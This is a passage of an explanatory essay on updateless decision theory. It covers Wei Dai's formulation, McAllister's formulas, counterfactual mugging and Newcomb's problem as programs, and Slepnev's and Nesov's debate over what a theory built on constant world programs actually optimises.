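# What Updateless Decision Theory Optimises: Fixed Programs, Fixed Preferences and the Missing Choice Variable

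## What updateless decision theory is given, and the question this raises

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given its beliefs and preferences. Its main theories agree that the agent should compare its options by what it can expect from each, but disagree about how to work that out. Causal decision theory, the dominant view in the field, counts the effects an action would cause. Evidential decision theory, its traditional rival, counts how well things go conditional on the agent's taking the action. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a younger proposal. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* summarises it in one line, saying that a UDT agent takes the action it would have committed to before making any observations.

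Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory on 13 August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. He did not use that name in the post, but its design later became known as UDT1, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*. The existing theories all ran into paradoxes, and Dai wanted to combine several ideas from the site's discussions with some of his own into a theory less prone to them. He starts by treating the agent as a piece of code and the world as a larger piece of code with the agent's code somewhere inside it.

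### Programs, runs and weights

Here, as in ordinary computing, a program is a finite text of instructions. When it runs, it passes through a series of states, and the complete record of these states is its execution history. Some programs need input to run, and their histories vary with it. A constant program has no inputs or parameters, so its code alone determines how it runs. For example, a program that multiplies 17 by 23 and prints the answer will print 391 every time, on every machine. Someone who hasn't done the multiplication doesn't know what it will print, but the program still has only one possible history.

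A world program is a program that represents one way the whole universe might be, including the agent's computation. Nobody knows which program, if any, describes our universe, so the agent has a list of candidates, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. A prior over programs gives each candidate a weight, and the weights add up to one. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner removes the candidates that the evidence rules out and scales up the remaining weights so that they add up to one again, whereas UDT keeps the original weights.

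The last thing UDT is given is a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an option is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is given the option. For a UDT agent, the outcomes are execution histories, so its preferences are about how certain programs run.

### Dai's algorithm

Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has access to its own source code S and a bit string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and it has to output a string Y. Advising the algorithm to run S doesn't help, because the question is what S should be.

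If S returns Y on input X, rather than some other string Z, then every program that calls S on X gets Y back and continues with that value. Dai calls these effects the computational consequences of Y. The logical consequences are a wider class, which also covers programs that never call S. Suppose that such a program calls a different subroutine S′, which somebody else wrote and which happens to give the same output as S on every input. From the output of S we can then infer the output of S′, and so what the rest of that program does. The link can also be looser. S′ might return only the first bit of what S returns, or agree with S on only some inputs. This wider class matters a great deal for UDT because an accurate predictor of the agent is such an S′.

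Dai extends this from abstract programs to the physical world by treating the universe as a program that runs S as a subroutine, or more generally as a mathematical object with S embedded in it. Preferences about the universe then become preferences about how that program runs. Dai lists how to translate them faithfully as an open problem.

With several candidate universes, the preferences have to cover all of them together. In the general form, the utility function takes a whole vector of histories ⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩, where E₁ is a history of P₁, E₂ a history of P₂, and so on. It might not split into parts. An agent could want some work of art to exist in at least one of two universes, and care little about a second copy in the other. But if what the agent wants in each program is independent of what happens in the rest, the utility function breaks up into a weight wᵢ and a separate utility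 uᵢ for each program:

$$U(E_1,E_2,\dots)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(E_i)$$

When people describe UDT, they usually have in mind the special case where the weights are the prior. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, which Vladimir Slepnev posted as cousin_it (2010), defines the theory by an initial distribution of weights on possible universes, which is never updated, and a utility function over what happens in each universe. The most general prior he had in mind was the Solomonoff prior, which covers all programs and gives shorter ones more weight. He did not think UDT required it, and for a toy problem, a small prior designed for that problem would be enough.

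S contains the list of programs and the utility function. When it receives X, it forms a probability distribution over vectors of execution histories for each possible output Y, then returns the Y with the highest expected utility. The distributions come from what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition", a module that produces reasonable beliefs about how programs will run. The programs are deterministic, but the agent needs probabilities because it can't do all the mathematics. It is like the person who hasn't multiplied 17 by 23, but with much longer calculations. Dai did not claim to know how such a module would work, and he called even the use of expected utility for this kind of uncertainty a temporary placeholder.

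Dai also considered making the list of programs as large as possible. The physicist Max Tegmark has suggested that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. An agent in that setting would need preferences over all of mathematics, and Dai thought a general decision theory should treat this as its default case. The agent would then "optimize" (Dai's quotation marks) mathematics, or at least the parts that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason about.

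### The formulas

Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out the design with nearly all of the motivation removed, which makes it easier to see what goes in. To specify a UDT1 agent one needs:

- a sequence of programs P₁, P₂, …;
- a set 𝒳 of inputs that the agent might receive and a set 𝒴 of outputs that it might produce;
- for each program Pᵢ, a set ℰᵢ of histories that it might have, so far as the agent or its designers know;
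- a utility function U on vectors E = ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩ of such histories;
- the mathematical intuition, as a function M.

M takes an input X, an output Y and a vector E. Its value M(X, Y, E) is the probability that every program Pᵢ has the history Eᵢ, if the agent were to return Y on receiving X. For each pair of X and Y these probabilities add up to one. On input X, the agent returns the Y that maximises

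$$EU_X(Y)=\sum_{E} M(X,Y,E)\,U(E)$$

where the sum runs over all vectors of candidate histories. There is no separate term for a prior. If the agent has one, it sits inside U as the weights wᵢ, and the formula then simplifies to

$$EU_X(Y)=\sum_i w_i\sum_{E_i} M_i(X,Y,E_i)\,u_i(E_i)$$

with Mᵢ for the probability that M gives to a particular history of Pᵢ. Two kinds of uncertainty sit side by side here. The wᵢ spread weight over which program is the world, and they stay fixed whatever the agent sees or supposes. The Mᵢ spread probability over how a given program runs, and they are the only part of the expression that changes with Y.

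In February 2010 Dai put forward a revised version, UDT1.1, because an agent that picks its output for each input separately can fail to coordinate with copies of itself that receive other inputs. The new version chooses a policy, meaning a complete mapping f from inputs to outputs. McAllister adds to the specification a set ℐ of mappings that the agent might, for all it knows, be implementing, and gives M two arguments where it had three. M(f, E) is the probability of the histories E if the agent were to implement f. The agent finds the mapping f* in ℐ that maximises

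$$EU(f)=\sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

and then, on receiving X, returns f*(X). The calculation of f* makes no use of X, so the agent could do it once, before any input arrives, and afterwards just look up its answers.

Neither formula specifies how to compute M, the mathematical intuition, which was only a placeholder in 2009 and 2010. McAllister remarks in a footnote that Dai seems to assume M can inspect the programs' full source code, but that the formalism doesn't need this, since Dai never explained precisely how M works. Later authors have tried to specify M using formal proofs and probabilities over logical statements.

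### Why "updateless"

The name is easiest to understand through an example. In March 2009, Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, had introduced a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a being who predicts people extremely well, tosses a fair coin. If it lands one way, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands the other way, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over the $100 had the coin landed the first way. The coin has landed the first way, and you must decide whether to give Omega the $100.

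Dai wrote this as a short program with one parameter, the coin. The agent starts with $100. If the coin is heads, the program calls S on the input "heads" and subtracts 100 if S returns the decision to give the money. If the coin is tails, the program runs Omega's prediction routine instead of calling S directly. The routine works out what S would return on "heads", and the program adds 10,000 if the routine predicts that S would give the money. (In Slepnev's version the agent pays on tails, which changes nothing.) Because the coin has two possible values, the program is equivalent to two constant programs, P("heads") and P("tails"), each with a weight of one half.

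Suppose utility equals dollars and the predictor is accurate. An agent that pays ends with $0 in the heads program and $10,100 in the tails program, while an agent that refuses keeps its $100 in both.

$$\text{pay: } 0.5\times 0+0.5\times 10{,}100=5{,}050 \qquad \text{refuse: } 0.5\times 100+0.5\times 100=100$$

So the UDT agent pays. An agent that updates its prior keeps the money, because on seeing "heads" it sets the weight of the tails program to zero and compares a balance of 0 with a balance of 100.

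The predictor can be far from perfect. Dai says only that giving must make the prediction "give" more likely by a large enough margin. Let p be the probability that Omega predicts "give" if the agent gives, and q the probability that Omega predicts "give" if the agent refuses. Giving is then worth 50 + 5,000p and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000q, so giving is better whenever p exceeds q by more than one percentage point. The values of p and q have to come from M.

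UDT1 and UDT1.1 agree on this case. Two inputs and two outputs allow four policies, but neither program depends on what S would do on "tails". The two policies that give on "heads" are worth 5,050 each, and the other two are worth 100 each.

People new to the theory tend to get stuck on the claim that knowing how the coin fell makes no difference. Under Slepnev's post, a commenter called NihilCredo asked him to expand on it. Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, replied that a UDT agent doesn't register that it "is" in one of the two universes. On his account, there are two universes with unchanging weights, the decision has logical implications in both, and the agent adds up the results. NihilCredo was still confused, because the agent in the story has learned which universe it is in. Slepnev answered that two places in the example depend logically on the agent's current state.

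The agent still uses its evidence, since the input X goes into its choice of output. But it never rules out programs because of X, and it usually doesn't need to. If a program never calls S on X and contains nothing else that depends on that output, it contributes the same amount to the sum for every Y, so keeping it does not change which Y is best. Counterfactual mugging is different only because the tails program, which the observation "heads" would have eliminated, contains a prediction of what S does on "heads".

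In Dai's second example, the same procedure reproduces ordinary learning. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it earns a logarithmic score, which rewards honest probabilities. The world program's parameter encodes the order of the draws, with 10! (3,628,800) possibilities, and S receives the list of draws so far. The policy with the best average score over all the orders is to state the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left. This is 1/2 at first, then 4/9 if the first ball was red, then 3/8 if the second was red too. A Bayesian would give the same numbers after updating. The UDT agent finds them by choosing the best mapping from histories of draws to predictions, while keeping equal weights on all the orders.

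### Newcomb's problem as a program

In counterfactual mugging there is a coin, and it is tempting to think that the agent's uncertainty about the coin is what gives it something to decide. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969, has no coin. There are two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque, and a predictor has put $1,000,000 in it if he predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if he predicted that you would take both. In Dai's style the problem comes out as a program along these lines:

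```
def P():
    if Predict(S, "boxes") == "one box":
        opaque = 1000000
    else:
        opaque = 0
    if S("boxes") == "one box":
        return opaque
    else:
        return opaque + 1000
```

The causal decision theorist points out that the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more either way. The UDT agent sees from the program that its own output matters in two places. The last four lines call S directly, and the first line depends on S through the predictor. If Predict is accurate because it runs a copy of S, the program returns 1,000,000 when S returns "one box" and 1,000 when S returns "two boxes", so the agent takes one box. By the same reasoning as before, a weak predictor is enough. One-boxing wins if it raises the probability of a full box by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

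P takes no arguments, so it is a constant program, like one that multiplies 17 by 23. It is the only world program on the list and has a weight of 1, so the prior adds no uncertainty, and utility is simply the number of dollars. Everything the agent doesn't know is about how P runs, including what S itself will return.

### Slepnev's question

Slepnev posted his explanation of UDT on 14 November 2010, saying that he had completely understood the theory only two days before. His doubts seem to have begun the next day. In a later comment he quoted an email he had written on "Nov 15", apparently of the same year, which opens with the question *What exactly is the optimization problem to which UDT is the solution?* He thought the difficulty lay in the theory's definition, which starts from fixed weights on the candidate programs and a utility for each way they might run. He objected that "once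 you fix these two mathematical structures, there's nothing left to optimize", and what happens will simply happen. He thought any answer would have to involve some new formal trick, and he asked for ideas about what it might be.

He quoted the email in a discussion about Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction built on the Solomonoff prior. Slepnev had started the discussion on 23 February 2011, according to the links under *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg*, another of his posts on the subject. The email came up in an exchange about whether somebody could write a UDT version of AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learner that no real computer could run. Slepnev wondered how an uncomputable agent was supposed to find itself inside a computable universe. The other participant was almost certainly Nesov, since he wrote of "ambient" dependence, a term Nesov had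 also used under the November post. He answered that Slepnev was taking AIXI too literally, and that one should treat the theory as a definition of the action an agent ought to take, with a universal prior over programs and a utility based on expected reward, and study that definition as mathematics. Seen that way, the list of programs, the weights and the utilities are all fixed mathematical objects, and Slepnev couldn't see where in them the choice was.

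Slepnev's list is shorter than McAllister's. It includes the programs, the weights and the utilities, but omits the set of outputs (or of policies) and the mathematical intuition M, which are the only two places in the formulas where anything varies. Slepnev knew the formulas, so this was hardly an oversight. M was the part that nobody had defined. It is meant to give probabilities for what the programs would do if S returned Y, including for every Y that S does not return.

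After sending the email, he tried to supply a formal trick himself, called "W/U/A", but reported that it "failed to clear things up". Searches found no definition of W/U/A.

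## The argument that nothing is left to optimise

An optimisation problem consists of a set of at least two alternatives and an objective function that assigns a number to each. Solving it means finding an alternative with the highest number. For example, if x can be 2, 5 or 7 and you want to maximise 10x − x², the values are 16, 25 and 21, so you pick 5. "Make 17 × 23 as large as possible" is not an optimisation problem, because the expression has no variable whose value you can choose.

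Slepnev complained that a prior and a utility function over constant programs leave us trying to maximise 17 × 23. Nesov had discussed the same oddity in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), about ten weeks before Slepnev's email. He wrote that a control problem usually comes with control variables, an explicit rule for how the outcome depends on them, and a cost function over the outcomes. Without the variables or the rule, the problem looks meaningless. Nesov thought an agent could still control a constant program, but he acknowledged that this needed explaining.

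### The premises

The objection is easier to test as an explicit argument:

1. Each world program Pᵢ is constant, and it already contains the agent's code S.
2. The code of a constant program determines its history, so each Pᵢ has exactly one history. Call it Eᵢ*.
3. The prior and the utility function turn these histories into a single number,

$$V=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(E_i^*)$$

4. A single number is not an objective over two or more alternatives.

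So the prior and the utility function, on their own, don't pose an optimisation problem.

In Newcomb's problem there is only one world program, with weight 1. Let S be a single line of code that returns "one box" on every input, and let the predictor run a copy of S. Then V is 1,000,000. If the line returns "two boxes" instead, V is 1,000. S is part of P, so changing S gives a different P, and the two numbers are not two values of one objective. Someone who has only the first program can calculate only the first number. To get both, they would have to mark where S goes and list what else could go there, and neither the prior nor the utility function contains that mark or list. They would also be asking a slightly different question. *Third-person counterfactuals* distinguishes asking whether another agent would have done better from asking whether this agent would have done better by acting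 differently.

A realistic S would be much longer than one line. It might analyse P, estimate the value of each output and return the one with the higher estimate. That makes V harder to calculate, but S is still a deterministic program and V is still one number.

The same difficulty arises outside UDT. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) tried to define exactly what the best decision is. The obvious definition is the available action that would give the highest expected utility if the agent took it. But a deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment will select exactly one action. Soares and Fallenstein ask which actions it could have taken, and how to construct an environment in which it does something it doesn't do. The first question is about the set of alternatives and the second is about the objective. They set aside the first and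 worked on how to evaluate the available actions, which they thought required a theory of counterfactual reasoning that nobody had yet produced.

The standard decision theories each have trouble evaluating actions here. Evidential decision theory uses probabilities conditional on the action, which are undefined if an accurate description of the environment gives the action a probability of zero. Causal decision theory can use a graph of causes with a node for the action. It cuts the node off from its own causes, sets it to each action in turn and works out the effects. This produces an objective, but someone has to supply the graph, and an accurate description of the agent would consist of transistors or neurons, with no single node for the action.

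The graph can also give the wrong expected payoffs. Soares and Fallenstein's example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Changing one agent's node doesn't change the other's, so the other cooperates with some fixed probability p. The expected payoff is then 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, so the theory recommends defection. But identical programs can't act differently, so the comparison relies on combinations of actions that can't occur.

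### Parameters and randomness

Some world programs don't look constant because they have a parameter that the agent doesn't set, like the coin in counterfactual mugging. We can split such a program into constant programs, one for each value of the parameter. S also takes inputs, but in Newcomb's problem the world program calls S on "boxes", which is part of the program's text.

We can't rely on the places where P calls S to supply the choice variable, though they look more promising because the agent's decision enters the world there. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov replaced every call with the agent's code, which leaves a program that runs as before but has no element we could call a control variable. Visible calls can also mislead, as in his version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor is a separately written program that computes the same output as the agent. If we treat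 the one visible call to the agent as the variable, the prediction stays the same when we vary the action, so taking both boxes looks better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that people who set decision problems define them from outside as functions of the agent, but this functional relationship is not observable from the inside.

Another option is to let the world program toss coins, so that its code determines a probability distribution over histories instead of a single history. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever choice S makes. If S always takes one box, the expected payoff is $900,000. If S takes one box with probability one half, it is $500,500. In both cases the expected payoff is a single number, because the odds are part of the code. We could also replace the random program with a list of constant programs, one for each sequence of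 random bits, and divide its weight among them.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) makes the related point that, although the best strategy in many games is to mix actions at random, an optimal decision algorithm would still arrive at that mixture deterministically.

Randomness does give us an objective with two values, though. If S takes each action with some positive probability, we can average the utility over the histories in which it takes one box, and separately over those in which it takes both. We have added only the rule that we should compare these conditional averages to the fixed program and preferences. Evidential decision theory uses this rule, and Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which it fails. An agent is almost certain to take the worse of two actions, and takes the better one only if cosmic rays hit it. If it takes the better action,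 it has therefore been damaged and would pay a significant sum to have itself reset, so the rule counts that payment against the better action.

Suppose the better action yields 100, the worse one yields 50, and the reset subtracts 80. The average is 20 for the better action and 50 for the worse, so the rule favours the worse action. These averages include the effects of whatever made the agent act as it did, which we want to exclude when making a decision. So random programs don't support the claim that the prior and the utility function are enough. They make it easy to define one addition to the prior and the utility function, but that addition can rank the actions wrongly.

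### More general preferences

V adds up a separate utility for each program, but UDT also allows a utility function U over whole vectors of histories, as with the agent that wants a work of art to exist in at least one of two universes. This changes very little, because the programs together have only one vector of real histories, and U gives that vector one number, U(E₁*, E₂*, …).

U also ranks many other vectors, but they can't all serve as alternatives, because some describe histories that can't happen. In Newcomb's problem, the highest-ranked history would be the one in which the opaque box is full and the agent takes both boxes, ending with $1,001,000. If the predictor runs a copy of S, no choice of S leads there. We would have to remove the impossible histories before looking for the best one, and given what the program actually does, only one remains. McAllister keeps more than one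 because his sets of candidate histories depend on what the agent or its designers know, so the extra histories come from their ignorance and not from U.

Dai's most ambitious case was the agent with preferences over all of mathematics. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* he suggested that its utility function might apply to conjunctions of sentences in formal set theory. He added that we might care about mathematical structures directly, whether or not they exist physically. The objection is clearest here, because we can imagine that a different physical universe had existed, but not that 17 times 23 had a different product. The agent's utility function covers a fixed body of truths, including what S returns.

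Unsettled questions elsewhere in mathematics give the agent no room to choose its output. The usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, and some philosophers think it has no definite truth value. But if S halts on X, its output is the result of a finite calculation. Even quite weak axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove what that result is, and nobody doubts that it is definite.

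Slepnev himself later proposed that a UDT agent could influence the universal prior. He published *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* in December 2011, ten months after he quoted his email. He was trying to solve a practical problem: how to make the agent care about our world when we don't know its physics. It seems very hard to find humans, or even paperclips, in the execution history of an arbitrary physics program. The universal prior avoids this because it assigns probabilities to finite strings of bits. In its simplest form, the weight of a string x is

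$$m(x)=\sum_{p\ \text{outputs}\ x}2^{-|p|}$$

where |p| is the length of program p in bits. Slepnev's idea was to choose a string that describes a paperclip and ask the agent to make that string more probable. Some of the programs in the sum describe worlds that contain the agent, so what those programs output can depend on what the agent does. He expected such an agent to remake our world so that it looked like a paperclip from as many points of view as possible, and he warned people not to build one.

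This seems to make the prior something the agent can change rather than a fixed weight. Slepnev wrote that we could see the agent as picking from several possible universal priors. But once we fix the programming language, every program either outputs x or doesn't, so m(x) has one value and only one of these priors is the universal prior. The others are possible in the sense that the agent can't rule them out. Slepnev likewise thought the agent could influence the prior because nobody completely knows this uncomputable object, and he took it as already established that UDT agents can control such things. So his proposal adds something for the agent to control but doesn't answer the question in his email.

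### Comparing the real output with the others anyway

Suppose we ignore all this and ask what would have happened if S had returned something else. Logic has a standard reading of "if", the material conditional, on which "If p, then q" is false when p is true and q is false, and true in every other case. Mathematicians need this reading because "If n is divisible by 4, then n is even" should hold for every whole number, including 3, which is neither divisible by 4 nor even.

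The material conditional works terribly for decisions. Suppose S takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Then "If S had taken both boxes, Santa Claus would have appeared" is true as a material conditional, because S didn't take both boxes. "If S had taken both boxes, Santa Claus would not have appeared" is true for the same reason. Anna Salamon's *Decision theory* (2009) quotes an older example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, about a piece of butter that was eaten yesterday and had never been heated. Read as material conditionals, "If it had been heated to 150°F, it would have melted" and "If it had been heated to 150°F, it would not have melted" are both true. Goodman concluded that we must mean something else by such sentences, and that the problem is to say what.

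The material reading therefore can't give us an objective, which has to assign one number to each alternative. Let the value of an output be the number u for which "if S returns this output, P returns u" is true. Only 1,000,000 qualifies for "one box", but every number qualifies for "two boxes". Slepnev made this point in the exchange where he quoted his email. He wrote that if the agent in fact chooses action A, an idealised outside evaluator will see that B would have given it a billion dollars and C a trillion.

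The mathematical intuition M is meant to prevent this, since it gives a proper probability distribution for every output. A set of outputs together with M defines an optimisation problem in the exact sense. But McAllister's specification only requires that the probabilities for each input and output are not negative and add up to one. M could therefore assign probability 1 to P returning 1,000 if S takes both boxes, and probability 1 to P returning 0 if S takes only one. S then takes both boxes, the predictor foresees it, and P returns 1,000, as M predicted. M's prediction about taking one box is mistaken, but it is still true as a material conditional because S never takes that action. Nesov raised the general worry with McAllister in 2010, in a discussion of two copies of an agent that had to give different answers. McAllister had written down an M that made the copies succeed, and Nesov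 replied that adjusting M could make the agent pick any available action, including the worst.

The butter example is milder than the agent's case because logic doesn't prevent the butter from being heated, so we can describe a consistent world in which somebody heated it. If S is a program that returns "one box", there is no consistent description in which S returns "two boxes" on the same input. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, point out that some counterpossibles seem sensible. For example, most experts reject P = NP, the conjecture that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. We can describe how the cryptography behind the internet would fail if P = NP were true, and the description would seem just as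 good after someone had proved the conjecture false. But by the principle of explosion, anything follows from a contradiction, so in purely formal terms no counterpossible is better than any other. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a decision theory that could use counterpossibles, but they were not sure it was even meaningful to ask which logical laws would fail and how far the failure would spread.

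Academic philosophers discuss a closely related problem. As *Decision-making under determinism* explains, causal decision theorists want to vary the agent's choice while holding fixed everything outside its causal control, including the distant past and the laws of nature. But if the laws are deterministic, the past and the laws together entail what the agent will do, so we can't hold both fixed and vary the choice. The post identifies this as the problem behind the philosopher Arif Ahmed's arguments against causal decision theory. In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow states the problem as two claims that both look true. The first is that if you had chosen differently, nothing would have violated the laws. The second is that if you had chosen differently, the universe would have begun in the same state. Standard theories of counterfactuals have to reject at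 least one of these claims, and Gallow outlines a theory that accepts both.

A theorist of this kind can at least consider a world with a slightly different past or slightly different laws, because neither is logically necessary. But a constant program's code contains its starting state and its rules of change, so if we alter either, we get another program, which may already be on UDT's list with its own weight.

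### McAllister's dutiful agent

All of this assumes that a UDT agent cares about how the programs run. In June 2010, before Slepnev's email, McAllister suggested a different view of the agent that leaves the theory unchanged. He was asking what a UDT agent could be thinking when it hands Omega the $100 in counterfactual mugging. It might regard all the possible worlds as equally real and itself as acting in all of them, or it might believe that only one world is actual and still care about the others. McAllister suggested a third possibility, that the agent cares only about the actual world, and there only about whether its act is right. The right act is the one that maximises a fixed function its builders put into it. He compared the agent to a deontologist, who judges acts by whether they fulfil a duty rather than by their consequences.

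On this view, an agent that pays Omega loses $100 but nothing it cares about. McAllister then described a "True Counterfactual Mugging", in which Omega asks the agent to give up utility instead of money. He argued that the agent couldn't do this, because whatever it chooses maximises its actual utility as well as its expected utility, since it wants only to do the act that its function rates highest and has done so.

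If McAllister is right, this utility is no use as an objective, because it is at its maximum whatever the agent does. If we reversed the sign of the built-in function, the agent would always do what its builders would like least, and this utility would still be at its maximum. The built-in function ranks the acts, and in UDT it is the expected utility formula with M inside it. McAllister accepted that calculating it involves counterfactuals, and denied only that the agent has to believe in the worlds they describe. So the agent needn't think there is any fact about what would have happened, but its builders still have to put numbers into M for acts it won't do.

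Nesov also criticised McAllister for writing as if a UDT agent always starts with a fixed probability for each possible world. Dai's general utility function needs no such probabilities, and the probabilities in Dai's formula, which come from M, are assigned to histories rather than worlds. McAllister agreed and added a note limiting his account to agents whose utility is a weighted sum over the programs, with the weights as probabilities of worlds, which excludes the agent with the work of art. He may have conceded more than he needed to, because any utility function U, together with M, gives each act a fixed score. An agent with the more general preferences could therefore still care only about doing the act with the highest score.

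## Whether not knowing one's own decision creates options

In his objection, Slepnev describes a world program from the position of someone who already knows how it runs, but the agent inside the program doesn't normally know what it will decide until it has decided. Nesov thought this ignorance was enough to give the agent something to choose.

### How an agent could control a constant program

*Controlling Constant Programs* starts by granting that the world program's code determines its output, but this doesn't mean the agent can deduce the output. At any moment the agent knows some logical facts and can derive others, though usually not enough to deduce the output, so every extra fact helps.

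Statements about the agent's own decision are unusual here. In Newcomb's problem, the agent generally can't derive whether "S returns 'one box'" is true, but it can make the statement true by returning "one box". It can do the same with "S returns 'two boxes'". So it can take each statement in turn and see what else would follow. If it knows that the prediction always matches the output of S, it can prove

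$$(S=\text{one}\Rightarrow P=1{,}000{,}000)\ \wedge\ (S=\text{two}\Rightarrow P=1{,}000)$$

where S and P stand for what the two programs return. Nesov called a statement like this a moral argument, because proving it justifies the agent in taking a particular action, in this case taking one box.

The arrows are material conditionals, so one of the two halves is true merely because its "if" clause is false. If the agent takes one box, the half about two boxes is true for this reason. The half about one box has a true "if" clause, and P returns 1,000,000. In Nesov's view, the agent has decided P's output by choosing its action.

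A commenter took this to mean that the agent has an axiom for deducing "S returns 'one box'" from the moral argument. Nesov replied that it doesn't need one, because its program is built to act on such arguments. The formula would also be true of an agent that proved it and then took both boxes. This agent takes one box because that is how its code responds to the proof.

With material conditionals, every number is a true consequence of the action not taken. Nesov's agent avoids this problem because it relies on what it can prove, and it can't prove which half of the formula is vacuous. Suppose it proved that taking both boxes yields 1,000 and also that it yields 2,000. P can't return both numbers, so the agent would have proved that it doesn't take both boxes. Nesov thought this normally can't happen before the agent decides. Each action therefore seems to have one consistent set of consequences.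 If the agent then takes one box, "P returns 1,000" contradicts the facts, but the agent couldn't derive the contradiction while deciding.

Nesov suggested that the possible worlds that go with the rejected actions are just descriptions that the agent can't refute. Whoever sets the problem doesn't have to list them or say how good they are. The agent can care only about what P actually does, and the apparent value of the alternatives comes from the structure of its moral arguments. This resolves one awkward feature of UDT, which is that its utility function ranks histories that can't occur.

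The argument depends heavily on the word "normally", though. Nesov could cite an algorithm of Slepnev's that found suitable conditionals by searching through proofs, but only in simple problems.

He called this kind of control "ambient control" and the theory that studies it ambient decision theory, of which UDT is an instance. The agent controls the program through every part whose behaviour follows from statements about the agent's decision, including a predictor that shares none of the agent's code. He wrote that "a priori, the agent is nowhere and everywhere", and part of the agent's job is to find out where it has control.

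*Can you control the past?* describes a prisoner's dilemma between two deterministic software twins that receive exactly the same inputs. By writing on a whiteboard, one twin can make the same words appear instantly on another whiteboard light-years away. No signal passes between them. The writing also doesn't change what was going to happen, because the code always determined what both twins would write.

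The word "control" is open to question here, because a calculator that multiplies 17 by 23 also has an output from which other facts follow, and we wouldn't say that it controls those facts. Nesov's agent differs in that it uses the conditionals to work out what follows from each possible output, and picks one on that basis.

### The view from outside

When Slepnev quoted his email, someone, apparently Nesov, replied by applying this argument to it. He called the problem a clash between free will and epistemology. The laws of physics define what you will do, but you can't infer it by considering those laws, because other considerations go into your decision. So "whatever happens, happens" doesn't help you decide.

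The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether or not he will pass his exam, so he shouldn't study. He is mistaken, because whether he passes depends partly on whether he studies. Similarly, what P returns depends on what S computes, and S's deliberation is one of the steps in P's run. Removing that step would give us a different program, which might return something else.

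Slepnev didn't dispute this. He pointed out that Nesov himself had proposed a definition of the right action for a UDT version of AIXI, and that using such a definition means viewing the agent from outside. Nesov answered that whatever happens, happens "if you are not deciding". He wrote that one can think of a correct decision from the inside, even if nobody can compute it in general and we only get glimpses of it. Slepnev then gave his example of the evaluator who sees that the actions not taken would have brought a billion and a trillion dollars, and asked if there was a way around that.

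Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, reaches nearly the same conclusion from ordinary physics. He imagines Fred, who knows everything causally upstream of your choice. If determinism holds, Fred knows what you will choose. The expected utility of your other option, given what Fred knows, is then undefined, because it is conditional on something impossible. Fred therefore can't rank your options, and neither can Slepnev's evaluator, because it can derive any value for the act you don't perform.

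Nesov last answered that the evaluator could consider the moral arguments that a longer deliberation would have turned up. Nesov added that normative considerations can only be used from the inside, so anyone who steps outside must also shift the decision problem to make room for them again.

With the suggestion about extra time, an outsider can fairly call some of S's decisions mistakes. Suppose S stops thinking early and takes both boxes because it hasn't noticed that the predictor runs a copy of it. With a little more time, it would have noticed this and found the moral argument for taking one box. But with a great deal more time, the longer calculation can run the original S to the end and find that it returned "two boxes". Every conclusion then follows from "S returns 'one box'", and the problem of the billion and the trillion returns. The extra time must therefore be neither too little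 nor too much, but nothing in the exchange determines the right amount.

Shifting the problem runs into the same difficulty. The outsider would have to set aside the fact that S returned "two boxes", but if they keep the code of S, they can derive that fact again by running it. So they also have to set aside some of what implies it, and different choices about what to set aside can leave different consequences for taking one box. Nesov saw that an outsider needs a modified problem, but he didn't say how to construct it.

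We can compare this with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. Every route has a length, however we search for a short one, so we can say how far a given method falls short of the best. A commenter on one of Slepnev's posts said he had once hoped for a description of the best decision that was just as independent of the method used to find it. He no longer saw how to get one, because "what would happen if I did X" had become so closely tied to the algorithm making the decision. Slepnev answered that we, unlike the agent, can see where the agent's code ends and the rest of the world program begins, so we can compare what the world program returns for different agents. This comparison would work as an objective, but it requires marking a place for the agent in the program, which Nesov had wanted to avoid.

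Nesov's argument explains why an agent inside a constant program should deliberate, and where its apparent alternatives come from. It doesn't give the outsider an objective, because there are no alternatives for anyone who knows what the agent will do.

### Must a deliberator be unable to predict herself?

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether an agent can predict her own choice while she is making it. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) separates two versions of the claim that she can't. On the weak thesis, she doesn't give any of her options a probability of zero or one. On the strong thesis, which Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defended, she gives them no probabilities at all.

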